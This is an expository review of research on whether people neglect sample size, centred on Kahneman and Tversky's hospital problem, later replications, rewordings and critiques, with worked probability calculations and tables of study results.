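# Do people ignore sample size? Replications and critiques of the claim

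## The hospital problem and the claim that people ignore sample size

Sample-size neglect is the tendency to treat a result from a small sample as if it were as reliable as one from a large sample. A sample is a set of cases taken from a population, such as a hundred flips of a coin or the babies born in a hospital on one day. Large samples tend to resemble the population they come from more closely than small ones do, and psychologists have argued since the 1960s about whether people without statistical training know this. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (1997), in *Intuitions About Sample Size*, quote a 1967 review by Peterson and Beach, which found statistical theory a good first approximation to how people draw inferences. But Kahneman and Tversky (1972), in *Subjective Probability*, argued that people judge probabilities by resemblance and largely disregard sample size. Their best-known evidence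 is a puzzle about two hospitals.

### The problem and its answer

A town has two hospitals. The larger one has about 45 births a day and the smaller one about 15. Roughly half of all babies are boys, but the exact percentage varies from day to day. For a year, each hospital records the days on which more than 60% of its births are boys. Which hospital records more such days? The possible answers are the larger hospital, the smaller hospital, and "about the same" (within 5% of each other).

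One day's births at one hospital are a sample. The counts of boys and girls in that sample (8 and 7, say) form a frequency distribution, which shows how the individual values within a single sample spread out. The daily proportions of boys over a year, 365 in all, form a sampling distribution, which shows how the results of many samples of the same size spread out. The hospital problem is about how much of the sampling distribution lies above 60%.

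Frequency distributions and sampling distributions are easy to confuse, and much of the later dispute depends on the difference between them. In Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer's example, the heights of 100 randomly chosen Italian men form a frequency distribution, while the average heights of many such groups form a sampling distribution. Suppose the sample grows until it includes every man in the country. The frequency distribution then matches the population's, with all its short and tall men, but the sampling distribution has only one value, because every sample has the same average.

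Sampling variability is how much an average or proportion differs from one random sample to the next, and it shrinks as samples grow. *Can we shift belief in the 'Law of Small Numbers'?* simulates men's heights with an average of 178 cm and a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 10 cm.

 In that simulation, averages of ten men have a standard deviation of about 3.2 cm, and averages of 60 men about 1.3 cm.

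The same calculation works for births. If each baby is a boy with probability 0.5, the standard deviation of the daily proportion of boys is √(0.25/n), where n is the number of births that day. That is 0.129 for 15 births and 0.075 for 45. A day with 60% boys is therefore about 0.8 standard deviations above average at the smaller hospital and 1.3 at the larger one, so such days are rarer there.

Nine boys out of 15 is exactly 60%, so the smaller hospital needs at least 10 boys to exceed 60%, which has a probability of 0.151. The larger hospital needs at least 28 boys out of 45, which has a probability of about 0.07. Over a year, the smaller hospital should record about 55 such days and the larger about 25.

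A simulation in *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* (Dingledine, 2018) gives different numbers, 98 days for the smaller hospital and 48 for the larger. These do not fit the strict reading of the question, and they still do not fit if days of exactly 60% are included, which gives about 111 and 42. But their ratio of roughly two to one is close to the correct one, and the answer is the smaller hospital either way.

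### What people answered in 1972

Of the 50 students who got this version, 10 correctly chose the smaller hospital, 12 chose the larger and 28 chose "about the same", according to *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?* (Cresswell and Speelman, 2020). *Qualitative meta-analysis on the Hospital Task* (Noll and Sharma, 2014) points out that Kahneman and Tversky also ran a version that asked about days with less than 60% boys, for which the correct answer is the larger hospital.

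Kahneman and Tversky explained the majority answer by representativeness, the idea that people judge how probable an outcome is by how much it resembles the population it came from and the process that produced it. Another problem from the same paper illustrates both kinds of resemblance. People were told that in a survey of families with six children, 72 families had the birth order girl, boy, girl, boy, boy, girl. They were then asked how many had the order boy, girl, boy, boy, boy, boy. The best estimate is also 72, because every exact order is equally likely, but 75 of 92 people judged the second order less common. Five boys and one girl do not resemble a population that is half girls. People also thought three boys followed by three girls less likely than a mixed-up order of three and three. Three boys followed by three girls matches the population's proportions but lacks the disorder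 that people expect of chance.

In the hospital problem, a day with 60% boys resembles a half-male population equally whether 9 babies out of 15 are boys or 27 out of 45. Sample size is not a property of the population, so someone who judges purely by resemblance has nothing to compare it with. In its strongest form, the claim is therefore that sample size has little or no effect on people's judgments of likelihood, even when the two cases differ in nothing else. This goes further than saying that people underrate sample size or find the arithmetic hard.

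The answers only partly fit the claim. Just over half of the 50 students said "about the same", as the theory predicts, but 22 thought the hospitals would differ. Of those 22, 12 chose the wrong hospital and 10 chose the right one. The students who thought size mattered evidently had little idea which way it mattered, although it is hard to say more because there were so few of them and some may have been guessing.

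A second task gives the strong claim better support. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to estimate the distribution of average height in samples of 10, 100 and 1,000 men. According to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* (Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues, 2021), participants produced the same distribution for all three sizes, giving an average above six feet the same probability in a group of ten as in a group of a thousand. If men's heights average 178 cm with a standard deviation of 10 cm, the true probability is about 6% for ten men and less than one in a million for a hundred.

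These distributions are harder to dismiss than a multiple-choice answer, because a person who was merely unsure might tick "about the same" but would be less likely to draw the same curve three times. The evidence depends on participants having understood that the question was about averages, and critics have since suggested that they drew the heights of individual men instead.

### Replications

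In a preregistered replication published in 2024, 623 people recruited online answered nine problems from the 1972 paper. Eight of the nine produced the original result. This is good support for representativeness as a general account. But some of the 1972 problems concern matters, such as birth order, where sample size plays no part, so the tally alone does not measure how far people neglect sample size.

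For the hospital problem itself, several smaller studies report how the answers divided.

| Study and participants | Number | Smaller (correct) | About the same | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahneman and Tversky, students | 50 | 20% | 56% | 24% |
| Dingledine, scientists | 44 | 41% | 52% | 7% |
| Cresswell and Speelman, first-year students, weak mathematics | 62 | 32% | 48% | 18% |
| First-year students, standard mathematics | 27 | 48% | 44% | 7% |
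| First-year students, advanced mathematics | 34 | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| Second-year students, advanced mathematics | 44 | 52% | 43% | 5% |
| Research academics in mathematics | 30 | 47% | 50% | 3% |

Dingledine gave the problem to faculty, postdoctoral fellows, graduate students and technicians in three science departments at Emory University, expecting them to reason more objectively than undergraduates. They did somewhat better, with 18 of 44 answering correctly. The paper puts the original sample at 97, which may include the students who got the "less than" version, but its reported p value of 0.041 matches a comparison of 18 of 44 with 10 of 50. Dingledine acknowledges that the test had a statistical power of only 52%, so the result is weak evidence that scientists do better on the problem.

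The same scientists also answered a question about kidney cancer rates in American counties. Some learned that the counties with the lowest rates are mostly rural and sparsely populated, and others learned the same about the counties with the highest rates. Both statements are true, because small populations produce extreme rates in both directions. Most explanations for the low rates cited diet, stress or poor diagnosis, and only one named the greater variance of small samples. None of the explanations for the high rates mentioned it. The wording of the hospital problem can't explain this result, although an open question about cancer does invite medical answers.

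Cresswell and Speelman tested whether mathematical training improves reasoning in five groups at an Australian university. About 43% of participants solved the hospital problem. The differences between groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.295), and a Bayesian version of the test favoured no difference by about 15 to 1. Still, 32% of the least-trained group solved it, against 48% of the other four groups combined, so a modest amount of mathematics might still help. Training beyond that point seems to add nothing. On the birth-order question in the same booklet, correct answers rose from 35% in the weakest group to 83% among the academics, but the hospital problem showed no similar rise. Cresswell and Speelman's explanation is that sampling theory is a separate topic which many mathematicians never study. If so, people who are good with numbers can make the error too.

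Every group in the table scored above the 20% recorded in 1972. The later participants were scientists or students at a selective university, and some may have seen the problem before, since it is now a textbook example. Cresswell and Speelman asked participants about this, but the answers were too unclear to analyse. The later figures therefore don't establish that the public has improved.

Results from schoolchildren point the other way. Noll and Sharma describe a 1997 study by Fischbein and Schnarch of 80 pupils and 18 trainee mathematics teachers, none of whom had studied probability. Only one of the 98 chose the smaller hospital. The share answering that the two were equal rose with age, from 10% in grade 5 (where most gave no answer) to 89% among the trainee teachers. Noll and Sharma suggest that school mathematics may encourage the mistake. Pupils spend years learning to recognise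 equal ratios, and the question contains a pair, 9 out of 15 and 27 out of 45. Recognising the equal ratios would lead to the same answer as representativeness, and multiple-choice responses don't show which of the two was responsible.

Hong and Feldman planned a related replication, of Tversky and Kahneman's 1971 paper on the "law of small numbers". That was Tversky and Kahneman's ironic name for the belief that even a small sample closely mirrors its population. According to Syed's *Should we believe in the "belief in the law of small numbers"?* (2023), the 1971 paper gave very little detail about its methods. Its participants were professional psychologists, whereas Hong and Feldman planned to put reworded versions of its questions to lay people. Unlike the original, they would also vary the sample size in each scenario, because a single sample size can show that people trust small samples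 too much but not whether they would trust larger ones more. Syed accepted the plan in June 2023, before any data existed.

### A weaker claim from economics

Economists have kept only part of the 1972 claim. Benjamin, Rabin and Raymond's 2016 model describes a person who expects too much variability in large samples, an error they call non-belief in the law of large numbers. (The law is the theorem that the proportion in a random sample converges on the true proportion as the sample grows.) Such a person imagines that each sample has its own underlying rate, near the true rate but not equal to it. To this person, flipping a fair coin a thousand times is like picking a slightly biased coin at random and flipping that one a thousand times.

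For a fair coin, the variance that this person expects in the proportion of heads is

σ² + (0.25 − σ²)/n,

where σ is the standard deviation of the imagined rates. With one flip the formula gives 0.25, which is correct. As n grows the second term fades, as it should, but the first never does. The model thus allows close to normal sensitivity to sample size among small samples, less among larger ones, and almost none once n is very large.

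In the hospital problem, suppose σ is 0.1 and the imagined rates follow a beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1. A person with these beliefs would expect about 77 days with more than 60% boys at the smaller hospital and 69 at the larger, whereas the true figures are 55 and 25. The smaller hospital still has more such days, but the difference is small enough to make "about the same" a tempting answer. If most people choose that answer, they may therefore have reduced sensitivity to sample size or none at all.

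Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017), in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, tested beliefs about large samples directly and paid participants small amounts for accuracy. The participants were 104 customers of a Pittsburgh food court and, later, 308 Berkeley students. A computer had simulated a million sets of ten coin flips and a million sets of a thousand, and participants estimated how often various numbers of heads had come up. The students also made estimates for sets of a million flips.

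The form of the question had a large effect. One comparison varied only the number of bins into which participants divided the possible outcomes of ten coin flips. The probability of exactly five heads is 24.6%. The food-court customers put it at 20% on average when five heads was one of eleven bins, and at 39% when the only other bin was "anything else". Among the students, the average rose from 28% to 34%. People seem to start from an even split across whatever bins they see and adjust too little.

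This casts doubt on earlier evidence that people expect too many extreme results. Extreme outcomes usually have low probabilities, so a tendency to split probability evenly across the bins will inflate people's estimates for them, whatever people believe about samples. Once Benjamin and colleagues accounted for the effect of the bins, people's beliefs about ten flips were reasonably accurate.

For a thousand flips they chose five bins of nearly equal probability, so a tendency to spread probability equally across the bins would distort the answers very little. The two outer bins, up to 487 heads and 513 or more, each have a true probability of 21.5%, but participants gave them 26% and 27%. Participants also gave the middle bin, 497 to 503 heads, 21% against a true 18%, and gave too little to the bins in between. They therefore did overestimate extreme results, though modestly, but they also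 overestimated nearly even splits, which the 2016 model does not predict. The results for a million flips were less consistent.

Taken at face value, these numbers are hard to reconcile with complete neglect of sample size. Someone who applied the distribution for ten flips to a thousand would put about 75% of the sets in the two outer bins, since every result except five heads out of ten falls outside the range from 488 to 512 per thousand. Participants put 53% there, and the correct figure is 43%. But the bins may have moved their answers closer to the correct figure, because someone with no idea who divided the probability evenly among the bins would have put 40% there.

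The 1972 height task has the same problem. Benjamin and colleagues credit Kahneman and Tversky with seeing that the number of bins has to stay the same when comparing beliefs about different sample sizes. This prevents a change of format from creating a difference between the reported distributions, but a tendency to spread probability evenly across the bins can still make them all look more alike than the underlying beliefs are.

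## What happens when the question is reworded

The hospital problem tests understanding of sample size only indirectly. Someone could know that small samples vary more and still not notice that a day's births are a sample, or could lose track of how the daily percentages relate to the yearly count. Some psychologists have therefore argued that people have some understanding of sample size that the original wording hides. They tested this by making the question easier, and the number of correct answers often rose. But some of the changes also made it easier to answer correctly without understanding sample size, and critics replied that people understand it only partly.

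### Shorter and simpler questions

Evans and Dusoir (1977), in *Proportionality and sample size as factors in intuitive statistical judgement*, began by describing two sets of coin tosses to 48 people and asking which set, if either, gave better evidence that the coin was biased. When both sets have the same proportion of heads, the larger set is better evidence. A fair coin gives at least 8 heads in 10 tosses about 5% of the time, but at least 32 heads in 40 tosses less than 0.01% of the time.

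Of the 48 people, 15 took sample size into account in more than 20 of 24 problems, 22 ignored it in more than 20, and 11 were inconsistent. Luck can't explain the 15, because someone who picked a set at random each time would choose the larger one that often only about once in 7,000 attempts. The average therefore hides two fairly distinct groups. Evans and Dusoir pointed out that representativeness predicts no group that consistently uses sample size. But the group that ignored it was larger, and Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer count the experiment as one in which people largely neglected sample size.

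Evans and Dusoir suspected that Kahneman and Tversky's questions were too complicated, and in a second experiment they simplified the hospital problem. According to Noll and Sharma, 80 polytechnic students each answered one of four versions, with 20 assigned to each. The question concerned either a year or a single day, and either "more than 60%" boys or "all" boys. Students could choose only the larger or the smaller hospital.

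| Question | More than 60% boys | All boys |
|---|---|---|
| Which hospital recorded more such days in a year? | 55% correct | 70% correct |
| Which hospital is more likely to have such a day? | 85% correct | 85% correct |

Evans and Dusoir blamed the complexity of the year-long question, which requires several steps. A person has to imagine 365 daily results at each hospital, work out which days count, and compare the two totals. For the one-day question, a person only has to judge which of two events is more likely. The expected number of days in a year is 365 times the probability for one day, so anyone who knows that the smaller hospital is more likely to exceed 60% on a given Monday knows enough to answer the longer question. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer later disputed this, arguing that the one-day version is a different kind of task, not merely a simpler one.

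Each version had 20 students, so the separate figures are rough. Across both wordings, 34 of 40 students answered the one-day version correctly and 25 of 40 the year-long version, a difference that chance would produce about 2% of the time. The evidence that the "all boys" wording helps is weaker, since it led to three more correct answers in the year-long version and no more in the one-day version.

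The year-long "all boys" question also did not let students choose the most accurate answer, "the same". A hospital with 15 births a day would have an all-boy day about once in 90 years, and one with 45 births a day practically never, so over a single year both would almost certainly record none.

### Extreme results and unequal samples

In a 1982 chapter that Noll and Sharma describe, the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel changed the cut-off less drastically, giving students versions of the hospital problem with cut-offs of 60%, 70% or 80% boys. At 60%, they mostly said "about the same", as in 1972. At 70%, the smaller hospital became the most common answer.

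Bar-Hillel still explains the answers by representativeness, but adds a step. People may regard 60% boys as close enough to 50% to be unremarkable, so they have no reason to ask which hospital would produce an unusual result. But 70% seems unusual to them, so they think of sample size and expect the smaller hospital to produce it.

However, changing the cut-off also changes how much the hospitals really differ. At 60%, the small hospital passes the cut-off on about 55 days a year and the large one on about 25. At 70%, the figures are about 22 and 1. A person who underrates the effect of sample size might overlook the first difference and notice the second. In Benjamin, Rabin and Raymond's model, the person who expected 77 days for the small hospital and 69 for the large one at the 60% cut-off would expect 40 and 20 at 70%. Bar-Hillel's results fit both explanations, and under both, people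 are somewhat sensitive to sample size.

Making the samples more unequal raises the same difficulty. Murray and colleagues studied this change in 1987, and Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer list it among those that affect people's answers, giving 1,000 births against 5 as an example. A hospital with five births a day would exceed 60% boys on about 68 days a year, and one with 1,000 would essentially never do so. If people do better on this version, it could be because they had not noticed the numbers of births before, or because they had noticed them but thought that 45 against 15 made little difference.

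### Removing the "about the same" option

Reagan (1989), in *Variations on a seminal demonstration of people's insensitivity to sample size*, tested the effect of the answer options. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer report that correct answers rose by more than 30 percentage points when people had to choose between the larger and the smaller sample.

Guessing could produce nearly all of this gain. If the 56% of students who said "about the same" in 1972 had been made to guess between the two hospitals, half of them, or 28% of the whole group, would have picked the smaller one. The share of correct answers would have risen from 20% to 48% without anyone understanding more. Reagan's gain is only slightly larger than 28 points, and guessing would account for all of it if a little over 60% of his participants would otherwise have said "about the same".

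An increase of this size gives no reason to think that some people who say "about the same" lean towards the smaller hospital and use the middle option to avoid committing themselves. Some may still do so, since the calculation doesn't prove that people guessed.

Evans and Dusoir also left out the option of saying that the hospitals were equal, so their percentages need the same correction. Their 55% on the original wording is close to the 48% expected from guessing, but their 85% on the one-day versions is far above it. If some students knew the answer and the rest guessed evenly, about 70% would have known it on the one-day versions and 10% on the original wording. Noll and Sharma object that leaving out the option also hides the most common error, because students who believed the hospitals were equal could not say so.

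A study by Reaburn (2008), summarised by Noll and Sharma, kept the simpler wording but restored the "equally likely" option. It asked 26 first-year statistics students at an Australian university which of two hospitals, one averaging 50 births a day and the other 10, was more likely to record at least 80% girls on a particular day. Although this version had a single day, an extreme result and very unequal samples, only 12 of the 26 (46%) chose the smaller hospital, while 10 said both were equally likely. That is higher than the 20% in 1972 but far below Evans and Dusoir's 85%. The groups differed in other ways, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that leaving out the option raised Evans and Dusoir's figure considerably.

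Younger people did worse on similarly worded questions. Watson and Moritz (2000) asked 41 Australian pupils whether a sample with more than 80% boys was more likely to contain 50 children or 20, and only eight chose the smaller sample. Sharma (1997) asked pupils in Fiji who was more likely to get at least 80% heads, a girl flipping a coin 50 times or a girl flipping it 10 times. None of the 13 who answered chose the girl with 10 flips.

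### Sample size or share of the population

Even people who trust larger samples may do so for a bad reason. Bar-Hillel (1979), in *The role of sample size in sample evaluation*, tested Kahneman and Tversky's statement that the link between sample size and sampling variability is "apparently not part of man's repertoire of intuitions". In a series of experiments, people judged larger samples to be more accurate, but they seemed to respond to the sample-to-population ratio, the share of the population that a sample includes. Some chose a smaller sample that covered a larger share of the population, even when this made the estimate less accurate.

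Innabi's *Students' Judgment of the Validity of Societal Statistical Generalization* quotes a related problem from Bar-Hillel's 1982 chapter, in which two firms poll voters about a referendum, one with a sample of 400 and the other with 1,000. Over 80% of 72 people said they would trust the estimate from the larger sample more, and only 4% chose the smaller. But both firms are polling the same voters, so the larger sample is also a larger share of the population. People who cared only about that share would have given the same answer as people who understood sample size. Telling the two groups apart requires a problem with populations of different sizes.

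Suppose half the voters in a town of 10,000 support a proposal, and so do half the voters in a city of a million. The standard deviation of the proportion in a random sample is

√(0.25/n) × √((N − n)/(N − 1)),

where n is the size of the sample and N the size of the population. The first factor is the one that applied to births. The second corrects for the share of the population in the sample. It is close to 1 when the share is small and falls to zero when the sample includes everyone.

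| Population | Sample | Share of population | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 2% | 3.5 points |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | 0.02% | 3.5 points |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 1.5 points |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.6 points |

A sample of 200 of the town's voters typically misses by more than twice as much as a sample of 1,000 of the city's. Someone who judges a sample by the share of the population it covers would still trust the town's sample more, because 2% is twenty times 0.1%. Making the population a hundred times larger hardly matters, because taking one voter out of a large population leaves the mix of the remaining voters almost unchanged, so each new voter is like another toss of the same coin.

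Smith (2004), in *A Sample/Population Size Activity*, notes that students find it counterintuitive that the share of the population sampled usually has little effect on a poll's accuracy. The share does matter when it is large, which may be where the intuition comes from. A sample of 400 has no sampling error in a village of 400 people. In a town of 800, the standard deviation of the estimate is 1.8 points, compared with 2.5 in a city of 80,000. The mistake is to apply the same intuition to polls that reach only a small part of the population.

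Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer think that Bar-Hillel's data only partly support her explanation, and that the results of her Problems 6 and 7 seem inconsistent with it. Evans and Dusoir's coin experiment also fits her explanation poorly. A coin can be tossed forever, so no set of tosses is a larger share of the population than another, yet 15 people consistently used sample size. The ratio of sample to population may mislead some people in polling problems, but it may not be all that people understand about samples.

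### Knowing a rule and applying it

In *On the study of statistical intuitions*, Kahneman and Tversky (1982) responded to such findings by distinguishing two kinds of error. People make an error of comprehension when they don't recognise that a rule is valid, and an error of application when they accept the rule but fail to use it.

Kahneman and Tversky used squash to illustrate an error of application. They asked squash players whether the better player has a greater chance of winning a game played to 9 points or to 15. All of the players knew some statistics, but most said that it made no difference. They then heard the argument that an atypical result is less likely in a large sample, so the better player should prefer the longer game. Almost all accepted it at once and admitted their mistake. They had understood the principle but had not thought of a game as a sample of points. If the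 better player wins 55% of rallies and every rally scores a point, the chance of winning is about 66% in a game to 9 and 71% in a game to 15.

Kahneman and Tversky later conceded much of what Evans and Dusoir had argued. They wrote that many adults lack generally valid intuitions about sample size but don't get every problem wrong. Bar-Hillel wrote in *Representativeness Reconsidered* (1982) that the two had moderated their position.

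Kahneman and Tversky were reluctant to treat every correct answer as evidence of understanding. They illustrated why with an imaginary dialogue in which Socrates leads a student to the answer to the hospital problem. The student agrees that a day's births are a sample, that larger samples deserve more confidence, and that a day with over 60% boys departs from the true proportion. By then the right conclusion is unavoidable. Each step is easy, but the student may never have been able to connect them alone. An experimenter can give similar help by accident. When people answer a series of problems that differ in only one respect, they tend to assume that this respect matters. Kahneman and Tversky cite a 1980 experiment by Fischhoff and Bar-Hillel in which people used irrelevant information because nothing else distinguished the problems.

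That objection applies to Evans and Dusoir's first experiment, where each person compared samples 24 times, but not to their second, where each student saw a single version of the hospital problem. Even so, Kahneman and Tversky attributed the sample-size effects found by Bar-Hillel and by Evans and Dusoir to clearer wording and more extreme results. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer take this explanation to mean that people may attend to sample size for the wrong reasons.

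Noll and Sharma quote a trainee teacher from a 2000 study by Watson who reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. The trainee argued that the larger hospital needs 27 boys, which is 90% of 30, while the smaller needs 9, which is 30% of 30, and correctly concluded that the smaller hospital would have more such days. But 30 is not the expected number of boys at either hospital.

Reaburn's students who chose the smaller hospital said that it was easier to depart from an even split there. Some explained that 8 girls in 10 births is only 3 more than expected, whereas 40 in 50 is 15 more. Those who chose the larger hospital said that it had more births from which the extra girls could come. Both statements are true, but deciding between them requires knowing that the typical variation in the number of girls grows with the square root of the number of births. That variation is about 1.6 girls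 for 10 births and 3.5 for 50, so 15 extra girls in 50 births is much more unusual than 3 extra in 10.

Innabi's own study removed the comparison between samples, which had hinted that their sizes mattered. It gave 600 pupils in Amman, Jordan, a story about a mother who asked some students whether a new examination worried them. She found that 80% were worried and concluded the same was true of the whole country. When she had asked five students, 43% of the pupils mentioned sample size in judging her conclusion. When she had asked 500, 17% did. Pupils may not have written down everything they considered, but the 43% is well below the 80% who picked the larger poll when they saw both sample sizes.

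In *Representativeness and fallacies of probability judgment* (1984), Bar-Hillel argued that people don't always give sample size its proper weight when they estimate probabilities, but do consider it when they say how confident they are. This fits the contrast between the polling problem, which asks whose estimate deserves more confidence, and the hospital problem, which asks how often something will happen.

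More recent work suggests that wording has such effects well beyond sample size. In *How People Use Statistics*, Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2025) gave people the same calculation in two forms, one about coloured balls drawn from urns and one about a witness who saw a taxi. The correct answer was 57% in both. Many people answered 25%, 50% or 80% in the urn version, but in the taxi version far more gave answers near 80% and almost nobody answered 50%. Bordalo and colleagues propose that people attend to the numbers a description makes prominent and neglect the others, and they intend this theory to cover insensitivity to sample size too. In the hospital problem, the prominent number may be the 60%, which is the same for both hospitals.

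## The view that people use sample size when they see chance at work

Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983) argued in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning* that whether people reason statistically depends on a problem's subject as well as its wording. In their view, people have statistical heuristics, which are rough intuitive equivalents of statistical principles, but use them only for some subjects. Three conditions make people more likely to use them: they can see the possible outcomes and that their observations are a sample, they recognise the role of chance, and their culture expects statistical reasoning about the subject.

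Throwing a die meets all three conditions. It has six visible outcomes, anyone can throw it again, and children learn early to call the result luck. A job interview meets none, because few people think of a short conversation as a sample of someone's behaviour, and no one can tell from it which topics came up by accident.

Nisbett and colleagues illustrate the intuition with a grandparent who says, "I can't understand it", because all nine of his grandchildren are boys. The remark sounds reasonable, but it would sound odd from someone with three grandchildren, all boys. The chance of all boys is about 1 in 512 for nine grandchildren and 1 in 8 for three. Nisbett and colleagues also cite Piaget and Inhelder's interviews with children about a pointer that could stop on any of eight colours. A seven-year-old correctly said that the pointer would miss a colour more often in ten spins than in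 twenty. If the colours are equally likely, the chance of missing at least one is about 97% in ten spins and 47% in twenty.

### When one case is enough

In their first study, Nisbett and colleagues asked 46 psychology students to imagine exploring an unfamiliar Pacific island. The students read about a new bird, the shreeble, that was blue and nested in a eucalyptus tree; a man of the Barratos tribe who was obese and had brown skin; and a rare element, floridium, that burned with a green flame and conducted electricity. Some students read about one case of each kind, some about three and some about 20, and all the cases of a kind had the same properties. For each property, the students estimated what percentage of all shreebles, Barratos men or samples of floridium would share it.

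Sample size had a large effect on estimates of obesity. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer put the correlation at r = 0.52, where 0 would mean no effect. For the bird's colour it was 0.23, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 11% of the time. For skin colour and both properties of floridium, the most common estimate was 100% even after a single case. Students generalised more confidently from one case of these properties than from 20 blue shreebles or 20 obese men.

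This can be perfectly good reasoning. If either every sample of an element conducts electricity or none does, one test settles the matter and another 19 add nothing. Body weight varies from person to person, so one obese man says little about his tribe. Suppose someone begins by thinking that every possible percentage of obese men is equally likely. After meeting n men, all obese, the best estimate of the proportion is

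(n + 1)/(n + 2),

which is 67% after one man, 80% after three and 95% after 20. Sample size should therefore affect the estimate for obesity but not for conductivity.

The students' explanations fit this account. For each property of floridium, 31 of the 46 mentioned that the element is uniform. Only five said anything similar about obesity, and 31 mentioned that it varies. Ten students complained that a sample was too small, nine of them about a property that most students thought was variable.

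The obesity result is hard to reconcile with the strong 1972 claim. One obese man resembles an all-obese tribe as much as 20 obese men do, so a person who judged only by resemblance would give the same estimate for both. Each student saw only one sample size, so students could not have picked up from the questions that size mattered. But obesity was the only property with a clear effect, and the students were estimating how common a trait is, not how much samples differ from one another. A person could get this right using only the idea that a trait with more examples is more common.

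A second study changed how uniform a group seemed. Nisbett and colleagues showed 115 University of Michigan students videotapes of a man making a choice, such as whether to hear rock or classical music, and asked how many of 100 other students at his university would choose the same. Some participants had first listed the university's most common subjects of study, ethnic backgrounds and religions. Those participants generalised more from the one man, presumably because the lists reminded them how similar most students are. Nobody saw a larger sample, so the study supports the claim about perceived variety but doesn't show that people use sample size.

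### Making chance visible

In the third study, 157 students read about David, a school leaver choosing between two colleges, and said where he should go. His friends at a small liberal arts college loved it, while his friends at an Ivy League university had many complaints. David visited each for a day and came away with the opposite impression. Of the students who read this version, 74% recommended the Ivy League university, favouring his two short visits over his friends' longer experience. In another version, David listed the classes and places he might visit and chose among them by dropping a pencil on the list. With this change, the share recommending the Ivy League university fell to 56%, and the share who mentioned the adequacy of the evidence rose from 35% to 56%.

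The pencil evidently made people think about sampling, but it moved their choices in the wrong direction. A random selection of classes is a fairer sample of a college than whatever David happened to see, so it should have made his impressions more credible. Nisbett and colleagues call the finding ironic. When people in a follow-up compared the two versions directly, those who preferred the randomly chosen evidence outnumbered those who preferred the other version four to one. People could tell which sample was better when they saw both, but the reminder of chance made them more suspicious of the random sample when they saw it alone.

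Experience may also help people recognise chance. The same 157 students read about either a football coach or a theatre director who found that the most brilliant performers at a tryout were usually less impressive during the season. This is an example of regression to the mean. An exceptional performance is usually partly due to luck, so the next one tends to be more ordinary. Students chose among five explanations, including that the performers had simply done better than usual that day.

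| Problem | Experienced | Inexperienced | p value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 56% of 52 | 35% of 26 | 0.10 |
| Acting | 59% of 17 | 29% of 62 | 0.025 |

The football difference could easily be chance, though the two problems together give stronger evidence (p = 0.001). People who play sport or act may differ from others in many ways, and Nisbett and colleagues acknowledge that these people may just have recognised a stock answer. The favoured explanation, which Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer count as the sample-size answer, also doesn't mention sample size. Someone could choose it knowing only that people have good days, without knowing that a longer tryout would be a better guide.

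### Lotteries, abilities and personalities

Jepson, Krantz and Nisbett (1983) compared topics more directly, using open-ended questions. One asked whether baseball's World Series, a best-of-seven contest, or American football's single-game Super Bowl was the better way to find a champion. One statistical answer was that anyone can get lucky in one game. (A team with a 55% chance in each game wins a best-of-seven series about 61% of the time.) Another problem described Henry, who had to choose between a course that earlier students rated highly and one whose first class he had enjoyed more. According to Nisbett and colleagues, 41% of answers about things that people can measure objectively, such as sporting results, were statistical, compared with 12% of answers about subjective judgements, such as Henry's choice.

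In another comparison, Jepson and colleagues added problems about lotteries and other plainly random events. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer looked only at the problems that fairly tested sample size, with samples of different sizes from the same population and the same kind of source. People took sample size into account in 82% of answers to the problems about random events and 57% of answers to the objective problems. But the 57% figure comes from a single problem, and none of the subjective problems met the criteria.

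Henry's dilemma shows why, because however many ratings he reads, he can't learn from their average how far his own tastes differ from other students'. Someone who tells him to trust his own impression may be neglecting sample size, or may think he is the best judge of what he likes. Nisbett and colleagues maintain that a statistical answer was appropriate for every problem, but concede that other people with statistical training might disagree.

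Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, dealt with part of this difficulty by writing the same kinds of problem about all three types of subject. For example, people compared a small sample with a large one in problems about slot machines, makes of car and colleges. Among trained and untrained participants combined, 75% of answers to the random problems were statistical, compared with 48% for the objective and 33% for the subjective ones. The three types ranked in the same order for all five kinds of problem, so the difference doesn't come from the structure of the questions. It may still come partly from how appropriate a statistical answer is to each subject.

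Kunda and Nisbett published two papers in 1986 on predictions about people. In one set of studies, participants estimated how likely one person was to outrank another on an ability or personality trait, given a small or large sample of information. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer report the effect of sample size as q, where 0.1 counts as a small effect, 0.3 as medium and 0.5 as large.

| Participants | Abilities | Traits |
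|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Psychologists | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| People who judged both small and large samples | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Lay people used sample size somewhat more when judging abilities than when judging personality traits, as the theory predicts. Nisbett and colleagues also expected people who know a subject to reason more statistically about it, but psychologists were less sensitive to sample size than lay people when judging personality. When the same people judged both small and large samples, sample size affected their judgments of traits at least as much as their judgments of abilities. People can evidently take sample size into account for personality when something draws their attention to it, although seeing both sizes may itself have hinted that size mattered.

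### The hospital problem as a counterexample

Most people get the hospital problem wrong, though it should be easy if visible chance leads people to use sample size. Each baby is either a boy or a girl, each day's births are a new sample, and the question says that the percentage of boys varies from day to day. Nisbett and colleagues agree that people surely regard the number of boys born on a given day as a matter of chance.

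They suggest two reasons. People may compare the 60% figure with 50%, which leads them back to judging by resemblance. They may also have little everyday experience of samples of 15 to 45, and so may not apply an intuition they formed on smaller ones. Either reason may be true, but neither follows from the three conditions, and both were proposed after the result they explain. The second is also hard to reconcile with Bar-Hillel's polling problem, where most people preferred the larger poll even though samples of 400 and 1,000 are further still from everyday experience.

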